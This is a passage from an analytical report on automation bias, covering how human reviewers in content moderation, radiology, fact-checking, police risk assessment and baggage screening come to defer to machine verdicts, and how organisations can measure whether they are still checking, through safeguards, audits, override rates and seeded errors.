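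There is still a good argument for showing reviewers earlier votes. Under Dutch case law, an image that looks harmless alone can be illegal if it belongs to a series that includes explicit abuse. When the two experts discussed 49 disputed files, series membership was the most common reason for disagreement, because sometimes only one of them had recognised the series. Seeing an earlier vote can help a reviewer who doesn't recognise the series. But it may be better to tell them which series the file belongs to, because they can check that.

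The experts did not always follow the first vote. In the visible phase, the two later experts agreed with each other on 97.1% of files, but all three votes matched on 91.6%, so both later experts overruled the first reviewer on about 5.5%. One expert said they would not follow colleagues' votes if they could not defend the decision in court.

These figures also change the meaning of one of the study's main findings, that adding a third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8% of cases. In most of those cases, the second reviewer had already disagreed with the first. The third reviewer can have been the first to disagree on at most 2.9% of files, the share on which the second and third reviewers differed. The 8% covers only the visible phase, because the researchers had no access to the first votes in the blind phase. Three blind votes might have revealed more disagreement.

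All the visible votes came from people, so we can only infer that a machine's verdicts would have the same effect. The experts said they were more likely to agree with colleagues they knew and trusted, and were more critical of new ones. They might treat software like a trusted colleague or like a newcomer. The inference is plausible because, in the face-matching experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, a verdict had about the same influence whether people thought it came from a computer or a person. But the participants were volunteers comparing faces, and they did not have to defend their answers in court.

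### Sending disputed cases to a panel

Software can also predict where people will disagree. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of discussion forums. They cite two studies in which moderators re-reviewed old comments and disagreed with the original decision 26% and 28% of the time. These disagreements go unnoticed because usually only one moderator handles each comment.

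Venire learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote. When a new comment arrives, it predicts every moderator's vote and recommends a panel if the team seems likely to split or to disagree with the moderator handling the case. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

Koshy and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. The first used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The most effective rule sent a panel the comments where the first person's decision differed most from the predicted majority. When about 30% of comments went to a panel, final decisions matched the majority almost as often as if all of them had. In a smaller and more realistic test with a real Reddit rule, about 60% of comments had to go to a panel to get a similar result.

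In that test, the software was 62% accurate at predicting whether people would largely agree about a comment, the same as human raters. Always predicting agreement would have been almost as accurate, because the published figures imply that raters largely agreed on about 61% of the comments.

Sending the most divisive comments to a panel barely improved consistency in the first simulation. If 60% of moderators would remove a comment, one moderator picked at random sides with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so only 65% of the time. If 80% would remove it, a panel raises the figure from 80% to 90%. Panels help most when a clear majority of the team agrees and the first moderator happens to be in the minority.

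This rule fails when a moderator defers to a wrong prediction from the software, because there is then no disagreement to trigger a panel. Koshy and colleagues watched six moderators use Venire for about 20 minutes each, as if they were new to a forum. Most said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, and three said their own view of a comment did not change. But one moderator, asked to imagine being unsure when the model seemed certain, said, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts."

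Five of the six found the system helpful for a newcomer. It could plausibly bring new moderators closer to the team's habits, but nobody measured whether it did. The majority view is a reasonable standard for a rule about rudeness, but the majority can be wrong about a child's age when reviewing child abuse material.

Moderators who share a queue may also work through it differently. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators and found that some worked straight through the queue, while others picked out urgent items or reports from users. Most of them regularly left the queue to look for context, which suggests that two moderators may judge the same comment on different evidence.

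### Too many items, too little time

Paid moderators may have little time for such checks. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). These moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* adds that companies expected at least 95% accuracy. At 1,500 items, that allows up to 75 mistakes per shift.

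The moderators often chose items they could decide quickly and left the difficult ones. On some platforms, they were more likely to remove a post than to make it less visible, because removal took two steps and the alternative took four. They also tended to rely on automated tools to remove flagged words, because this was quicker than assessing the posts themselves. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this reliance is, but it is what we would expect if people defer to software to save effort.

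One of the Dutch police experts described reviewing 120,000 images in a day and thought they had probably missed something. Over eight hours, that would be about four per second. At this pace, a rule that a person must review every file gives much less protection than it seems to.

### Less exposure or more checking?

All 14 experts whom Rottier and colleagues interviewed mentioned the psychological strain of repeatedly seeing abuse material. Software can reduce the number of images people have to see, but HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes that the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing.

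Reviewers benefit greatly from seeing less abuse material, and sometimes reducing their exposure has little downside. Hash matching spares them files that people have already judged, so it removes few useful checks as long as the first judgement was right. Ranking changes which files reviewers see first, but it reduces exposure only if they stop before the end of the queue. If they stop early, any illegal files near the bottom stay online, and reviewers who do reach those files may be less alert, as with other ranked lists.

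Dropping the routine third review reduces reviewers' exposure to abuse material, but it lets through far more mistakes if the first two votes aren't independent. Reviewing 100,000 new files three times each takes 300,000 viewings. If two people vote blind and a third looks only when they disagree, the Dutch blind disagreement rate implies about 211,000 viewings, or 30% fewer. Nobody then catches the mistakes the first two share. In the example above, these affect about 3 files per 1,000 when the votes are blind, but between 27 and 56 when the second reviewer can see the first vote.

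If software provided the first vote and one person confirmed it, the number of viewings would fall to 100,000. But if that person relied on the software as much as the second reviewer in the example relies on the first, they would catch at most about half of its mistakes. Each mislabelled file that entered a hash database would then lead to further removals without another human check.

Rottier and colleagues cite research in which blurring images or showing them in greyscale reduced the immediate emotional impact on reviewers without making them much less accurate. They also recommend software that groups related images, which limits repeated exposure and could help reviewers recognise a series.

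## Which safeguards help reviewers catch machine errors?

A useful safeguard makes reviewers better at telling the software's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, so a trial has to count how often they accept each kind. Telling reviewers that the software is bad, for example, could make them accept fewer wrong verdicts, but they would also reject more correct ones, which would defeat the purpose of using it.

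Warnings tend not to help people judge when to rely on a model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions, they became more confident after relying on it badly.

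### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

A reviewer who has to decide before seeing the software's answer must at least examine the item. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says this requirement takes fewer resources than any other available protection against anchoring on that answer.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) gives this advice little support. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly made 30% of the recommendations wrong but plausible by moving them one category on a scale like BI-RADS. In half of these readings, the radiologists saw the recommendation before judging the mammogram,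 and in the other half, afterwards.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results without heatmaps, from which the middle row follows:

| Radiologists' experience | Followed wrong advice they saw first | Changed a correct reading after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All | 36.1% | 33.9% |

Judging first therefore made a difference of only about 2 percentage points. Each overall rate is based on just 180 readings, so the true benefit could be as large as 12 points, or there could be none. The comparison may even overstate the benefit. When the advice came afterwards, the researchers counted only radiologists who gave up a correct reading, but when it came first, they presumably also counted some who would have chosen the same wrong category without it.

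The differences by experience are also uncertain because each group had only two radiologists. When the advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 readings and the most experienced pair in 18, so one unusually trusting person could account for the gap. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the recommendations were wrong, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often radiologists follow wrong advice in ordinary screening.

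A much larger experiment found more benefit from judging first. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. They randomly assigned people to see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own decision. When the suggestion was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen it first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

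Judging first probably helps somewhat, given the size of this experiment and its random assignment. It ensures that reviewers look at the item, but it doesn't determine what they do when the software disagrees, which is when Pesapane's radiologists gave up correct readings. It also takes time, because reviewers must do the whole job before getting any help. In a ranked queue, it isn't fully possible, because the item's position is already a hint.

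### Heatmaps and other explanations

In the Milan experiment, heatmaps (coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output) roughly halved the radiologists' errors. With heatmaps, they followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when they saw it first, and gave up a correct reading in 17.2% when they saw it second. The least experienced pair improved most when advice came first, with their error rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the most experienced pair still went wrong in about one case in six. On mammograms with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the radiologists do not seem to have become too sceptical of good advice.

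The true effect may be smaller, because the heatmap phase came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for a third time. AuntMinnieEurope also reports odds ratios adjusted for other factors, 0.56 for advice seen first and 0.61 for advice seen second. These ratios would lower both original rates only to about 24%, a cut of roughly a third.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. They changed the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still came from the model's original analysis, so a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may match the wrong recommendation.

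Heatmaps did not protect the members of the public in Xu's experiment from the AI's errors. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging alone.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
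|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heatmap made almost no difference compared with the bare prediction. The written explanation made people more deferential whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with showing confidence alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that tracked only the average would probably adopt the explanations, although they make people less likely to catch the machine's errors.

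Wrong advice did not reduce the physicians' accuracy, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they did best when the AI gave only a prediction. However, the task was very hard. Physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. They could also list three diagnoses, which let them include the AI's suggestion without giving up their own.

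*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's explanation keep reviewers from catching its errors. Online raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group had no help.

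The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But on the sentences that the AI got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing raters a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while the evidence that showing a verdict alone did harm was inconclusive.

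Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79.3% accuracy. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy. This was the only form of help that improved accuracy across the 280 sentences.

By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with confidence scores made them less accurate. A display that helps new raters may therefore make them less accurate once they have experience.

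These mixed results make more sense if explanations help mainly when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A rater can compare a quotation with a sentence in seconds, but checking a claim that a mole is asymmetrical takes much the same skill as diagnosing it. A heatmap may let an experienced radiologist quickly dismiss a harmless patch, but it is unlikely to help with a cancer the software has missed.

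### Software that withholds doubtful verdicts

With selective prediction, the software shows a verdict only when it seems likely to be right, and otherwise leaves the decision to the reviewer. Designers often assume that reviewers will then decide as if they had no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

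The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions based on real hospital records. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician did three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored each condition separately. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's predictions. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each doubtful prediction.

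The table covers the conditions for which the mechanism had identified a potentially harmful prediction:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do more harm here than giving an unneeded one, so the modest recovery in accuracy could overstate the benefit.

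The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the missed treatments in both AI groups. Prior experience with AI may also matter. Clinicians who had used AI tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than at baseline when the predictions were withheld, while those who had not missed 13 points more. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians.

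Choosing which predictions to withhold would be much harder in real software. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were correct. An ordinary system has to rely on its own confidence. The DeepMind fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. Hiding its verdicts on those 280 would have removed about 111 wrong verdicts and 169 correct ones, and left about 125 wrong verdicts on the screen, all with higher confidence.

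Jain and colleagues instead let the AI judge the sentences it was more confident about and gave only the other 280 to people. When several raters with access to the evidence voted on each of these, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than the AI or the people achieved alone. But about three quarters of the remaining mistakes were on sentences that no person had checked.

### Asking reviewers for their reasons

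Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that make people stop and think before they accept advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested one with 129 students on a data science course. The students wrote a short research proposal, and a language model suggested eight changes, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

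Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. In the threshold model used for the ranked queue, this corresponds to a rise in skill (d) from about 0.5 to 1.3.

It is less clear why the prompt worked. Many of the written reasons were superficial, so pausing, or expecting to defend a decision, may have mattered more than the reasoning. The students were also revising a class exercise in which half of the advice was bad, but reviewers who rarely see a machine error might soon start writing the same sentence every time.

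The students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only rejecting a figure meant extra work, and participants let more wrong figures through. Many workplaces also add work only when reviewers overrule the machine. In Allegheny County, for example, a call screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" report but not to pass it on. An organisation that asks for reasons only when reviewers overrule the machine may be encouraging them to defer.

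The main drawback is the extra time. If a moderator normally spends 15 to 20 seconds on an item, adding a 30-second note would make each decision take about two and a half to three times as long. People may also resent the prompts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the most effective prompts were often those that people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

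Such prompts also sometimes fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. They worked particularly badly for people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how willing someone is to do demanding mental work when it isn't required. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise cites evidence that people with high scores benefit more, so these prompts may help least the people who are most likely to skip a check.

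### Training and confidence signals

Telling people that a machine can be wrong is not enough. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had just been reminded about the other indicators. Pesapane and colleagues recommend more specific training, in which radiologists study the AI's typical mistakes and discuss cases where they disagreed with it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what a warning signal adds for doctors who already have AI training. The 72 doctors received six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. A randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average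 of ratings from three language models of different families.

Reviewers graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Training had therefore left room for improvement, but this result doesn't show how much the training helped, because every physician received it. The main score also combines cases with and without errors, so it doesn't measure how many more errors the physicians caught.

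The traffic light is a second machine opinion. It may work well on errors planted by researchers, because other language models can often spot them. It would be less effective against mistakes that all the models share, and a green light on such a mistake could make a physician even less likely to question it.

Practice at the task itself could also help. The DeepMind raters became more accurate between rounds, though this may be partly because weaker raters left. But greater skill helps only if reviewers use it. In the first worked example, the expert and the novice both usually copied the machine, so the expert caught only a few more of its mistakes.

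### Keeping one reviewer away from the machine

A second reviewer may catch a machine error that the first one accepted, but this is less likely if both have seen the machine's wrong verdict. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists double-read mammograms and discussed them to reach a consensus, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Half the women had cancer. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Because the reading with AI always came second, it is hard to say how much of this the AI caused, but a second reader and a discussion did not prevent the extra missed cancers.

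Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that journals may do best to give an AI report to only one of a manuscript's two reviewers. A human review is useful to an editor mainly for what it adds to the AI's assessment. If both reviewers read the same report, they may repeat its mistakes, examine similar parts of the paper and overlook the same problems. Giving the report to one reviewer lets the editor get AI help while keeping the other reviewer's opinion independent.

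Suppose a paper has one serious flaw, and each reviewer working alone has a 50% chance of finding it. Suppose also that a reviewer with the AI report finds the flaw 90% of the time if the report mentions it, but only 35% of the time if it doesn't, because the reviewer spends more time on other matters. The table shows how often at least one reviewer finds the flaw.

| Who sees the report | AI finds 60% of flaws | AI finds 80% of flaws | Only flaws the AI missed |
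|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One reviewer | 84% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Both reviewers | 82.5% | 90.8% | 57.8% |

With the weaker AI, giving the report to one reviewer works best. With the stronger AI, giving it to both is slightly better overall, although they then miss more of the flaws that the AI missed. The two policies perform equally well when the AI finds about 71% of flaws. If the report did not distract reviewers from what it left out, giving it to both would always catch more flaws in this example. For Gans, too, the best policy depends on how the report changes reviewers' effort and the questions they investigate.

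The argument is theoretical, and a journal may struggle to enforce the rule because a reviewer who doesn't get the official report can ask a chatbot for one. Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who gets the report and compare how often reviewers disagree. Journals could do this without knowing how good each paper is, but closer agreement would not necessarily mean better reviews. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Fighting Fire with Fire* also recommends pilot experiments, with measures including decision accuracy and reviewers' effort.

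Blind second review also hides the first reviewer's verdict, because a machine's mistake can reach the second reviewer through it. In peer review, withholding the AI report may be enough if the reviewers work separately. The Dutch police experts agreed much more closely when they could see earlier votes, which suggests that withholding the report isn't enough in a hospital or hotline where the second person confirms the first one's decision.

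Independent review leaves more disagreements for a third person to settle. In the first worked example, an expert who worked blind shared far fewer errors with the novice, but the two would disagree on about 21% of items, compared with 10% when both saw the machine's verdict.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Error reduced | Cost or risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI | Following wrong advice | A full unaided judgement on every item | Mixed: a large randomised experiment found a benefit, but six radiologists showed little |
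| Heatmaps | Following a wrong category | May make a wrong verdict more convincing | Weak: large effect among six radiologists, none among lay people |
| Evidence without a verdict | Accepting wrong verdicts | Smaller gains when the AI is right; benefit faded with practice | Moderate: one large experiment with online raters |
| Withholding doubtful verdicts | Mainly errors of commission | More missed problems than with no AI | Moderate: 259 clinicians, but an unrealistically good filter |
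| Written reasons for accepting and rejecting | Accepting flawed suggestions | Time and frustration | Moderate for students; related prompts failed in psychiatric decisions |
| Accuracy and confidence signals after AI training | Poor reasoning with faulty advice | Reviewers may defer to the signal | Limited: one randomised trial with 72 physicians; effect of training unknown |
| AI report for one reviewer only | Mistakes shared by both reviewers | Less AI help; hard to enforce | Theoretical |
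| Blind second review | Mistakes passed from the machine or first reviewer | A second full review and more disputes | Strong reasoning; indirect evidence from police experts |

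## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still checking?

A safeguard that worked on students or physicians in an experiment may not work in a busy office, so an organisation has to measure how much its own reviewers check. The figures it already collects on accuracy, agreement and speed are of little use for this, because all three can improve while reviewers check less.

Suppose a machine is right on 95% of yes/no items and each reviewer, working alone, is right on 85%. A full check takes 60 seconds, and copying the machine's verdict takes 10. At first, reviewers copy half of the machine's verdicts. A year later they copy 90%. As in the first deference example, they are as likely to copy a wrong verdict as a correct one.

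| | Copying half | Copying nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 84% | 96% |
| Average time per item | 35 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Machine errors corrected | 42.5% | 8.5% |

A manager who saw only the first three rows would have good reason to be pleased. The fourth row is harder to obtain because it needs items that the machine got wrong and for which the organisation knows the right answer. A routine quality check of 200 random decisions would contain only about ten such items.

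### Machine errors and abandoned judgements

The most direct measure of checking is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct. An organisation can identify those errors by looking at cases where the truth emerged later, or by asking a panel of experts to judge a sample of items without seeing the machine's output. It should count false alarms and missed problems separately, since reviewers who dismiss a false alarm can still feel reassured when the software marks nothing.

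The organisation can also measure how often reviewers give up a correct judgement after seeing the machine's verdict. To do this, it asks them to record a decision on a random sample of items before the verdict appears. In The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Ujué Agudo, who studies AI's influence on human decisions, recommends that people decide first.

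The measured rate of deference depends heavily on the denominator. If the machine is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, reviewers might judge 42 of those 50 correctly at first and then abandon 15 of the 42 when they see the machine's answer. Those 15 are only 1.5% of all items, which looks harmless, but they are 36% of the correct judgements that a wrong verdict put at risk. Even 36% probably understates how often reviewers defer in ordinary work, because they have to examine an item to record a first judgement, and on an ordinary day they may not examine it.

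Both measures are worth splitting by experience, because newcomers and veterans in the Cologne mammography experiment differed noticeably only when the suggestions were wrong. People who learned the job with the machine should form a separate group from those who learned without it.

### Auditing what the machine did not flag

Errors of omission are easy to overlook because nobody examines the item again. An organisation can look for them by having an auditor review a random sample of unflagged items blind, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that the auditor can't guess which are which.

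These audits need to be large when problems are rare. Suppose a machine flags 2,000 of 100,000 items and reviewers find 500 real problems among them. An auditor then checks 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged items and finds two more. At that rate, the unflagged items would contain about 196 problems, so the whole process would have caught 72% of the total. But because this estimate is based on only two problems, the margin of error runs from about 24 missed problems to about 700, which puts the share caught anywhere from 41% to 95%.

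Even if an audit of n items turns up no problems, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. For 1,000 items that is 3 per 1,000, or nearly 300 missed problems in this queue. An auditor can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the machine's threshold, where missed problems are likely to be most common, and then weighting the results to match the whole queue.

Later events sometimes reveal errors that an audit would otherwise have to find. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software rates the risk of another attack from "negligible" to "extreme". That rating largely determines how much protection the woman gets. The New York Times reports that about 8% of women rated "negligible" and 14% of those rated "low" later reported further harm. Of 98 women later killed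 by a partner or former partner, 55 had been rated "negligible" or "low".

The software may still work despite that last figure, because 83% of active cases carry a rating of little risk. If the share was similar throughout, women with higher ratings were killed at roughly four times the rate of the others, despite getting more protection. The score therefore seems informative, but most of these deaths were among women whom the police had least reason to watch. The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner. Those are fair objections to using the deaths as a measure of accuracy, but low-rated cases still need follow-up, because nothing else would reveal that these women were in danger.

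### What override rates reveal

Spanish police can overrule VioGén's rating, but officials told The New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time. The same figure appears in a 2014 study, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Critics take this high rate as a sign that the police let the software decide.

An organisation can't tell from an override rate whether its reviewers are still checking unless it also has an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Together, the two figures limit how many of the machine's errors the reviewers can have corrected. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule 2% of its verdicts, they can have corrected at most two in five of its errors. If they overrule 5%, they could have corrected every error if the machine is wrong 4% of the time, but at most a quarter of them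 if it is wrong 20% of the time.

The true figure is usually worse than this limit, because some overrides are mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers who copy nine verdicts in ten overrule 1.85% of the machine's verdicts, or 18 to 19 per 1,000. Only about 4 of those overrides correct one of the machine's 50 errors, and the other 14 or so replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

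A better benchmark is how often reviewers disagree with the machine when they can't see its verdict. For a yes/no decision, if they copy good and bad verdicts equally often,

override rate = (1 − deference rate) × blind disagreement rate

In the example, reviewers who work blind disagree with the machine on 18.5% of items. If reviewers who see its verdicts override only 1.85% of them, that implies they copy 90%. Some gap is healthy, since a reviewer who knows that the machine is usually right should sometimes defer to it. A gap this wide, or one that keeps growing while the machine stays the same, is a reason to check what reviewers do when the machine is wrong.

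A low override rate can have causes other than trust. Reviewers may need a supervisor's approval to disagree, or the software may have improved. In Spain, it is hard to tell which cause applies. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police officers use the tool in their decisions. The ministry has rarely given academics access to the data and is wary of an external audit, which it fears could compromise the women's security.

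Once a reviewer accepts a score, it can influence later decisions too. In 2016, a Spanish judge refused a woman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. An organisation that counts only the first reviewer's overrides will not notice when the next person relies on the same score.

### Seeded errors and baggage screening

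An organisation can test its reviewers without waiting for the machine to make mistakes, by placing items with a known wrong verdict in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The established model for these seeded errors is airport baggage screening, where the practice is called threat image projection.

The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed. Real bombs are so rare that without these projections screeners would get almost no practice or feedback and would be prone to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. The system also scores each screener on the projections,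 and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold.

To find out whether these scores mean anything, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences and not from luck. A reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 projections per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. The figures follow a standard formula for a test that becomes k times as long:

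new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months, which is usually enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9.

The test also became less informative over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projections in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The average catch rate had risen, so many screeners scored near the maximum and were harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

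The scores are a useful but loose predictor of how well screeners find real objects. The analysis includes 1,184 covert tests at the airport, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners caught the item in 79% of them. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone will find 90% of real threats.

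Some projections are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 screeners to search 600 bag images with and without the projected threat. About one projection in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned threats were easier to find, but without them the airport's miss rate would have been only slightly higher, at about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

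It is less certain whether projections make screeners better at finding real threats. Every screener in the study by Buser and colleagues had them, so there is no comparison group, and the catch rate could have risen because screeners came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. This is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests.

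### From baggage to machine verdicts

The X-ray machines in that study had no automatic explosive detection, so the projections tested how well screeners search, not whether they overrule the machine when it is wrong. Airports now need to know both. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment designed to test whether screeners look less carefully when software highlights guns and knives, and what happens when the software misses a threat.

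In AI-assisted review, a seeded error is a case with a known right answer paired with a wrong machine verdict, such as a scan with a confirmed tumour left unmarked or a harmless post flagged as harmful. The machine's past mistakes make the best seeds, because invented ones may not resemble the mistakes it really makes. An organisation also needs to include cases where the machine's verdict is known to be right, or it can't tell careful reviewers from those who reject every verdict.

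Someone must withdraw each seeded item before the decision on it takes effect, or an investigator could visit a family because of a test. Reviewers should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not where. In work with abuse material, each seeded item is one more distressing image for someone to see, which is a reason to use few of them.

Seeding may make reviewers more alert, because it adds errors to the queue. If the machine is wrong on 1% of items and the organisation seeds errors into another 1%, reviewers meet twice as many errors as before. That could be a benefit in itself, but the catch rate measured with seeding might not hold if the organisation stopped.

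### How many seeded errors are enough?

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. The true catch rate could be 50% or 70%. With only 20 seeded errors, the margin is about 21 points, so a league table of individual reviewers based on 20 items each would mostly rank them by luck.

Comparing two groups takes more items. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false positive, each group needs about

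(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 353 items

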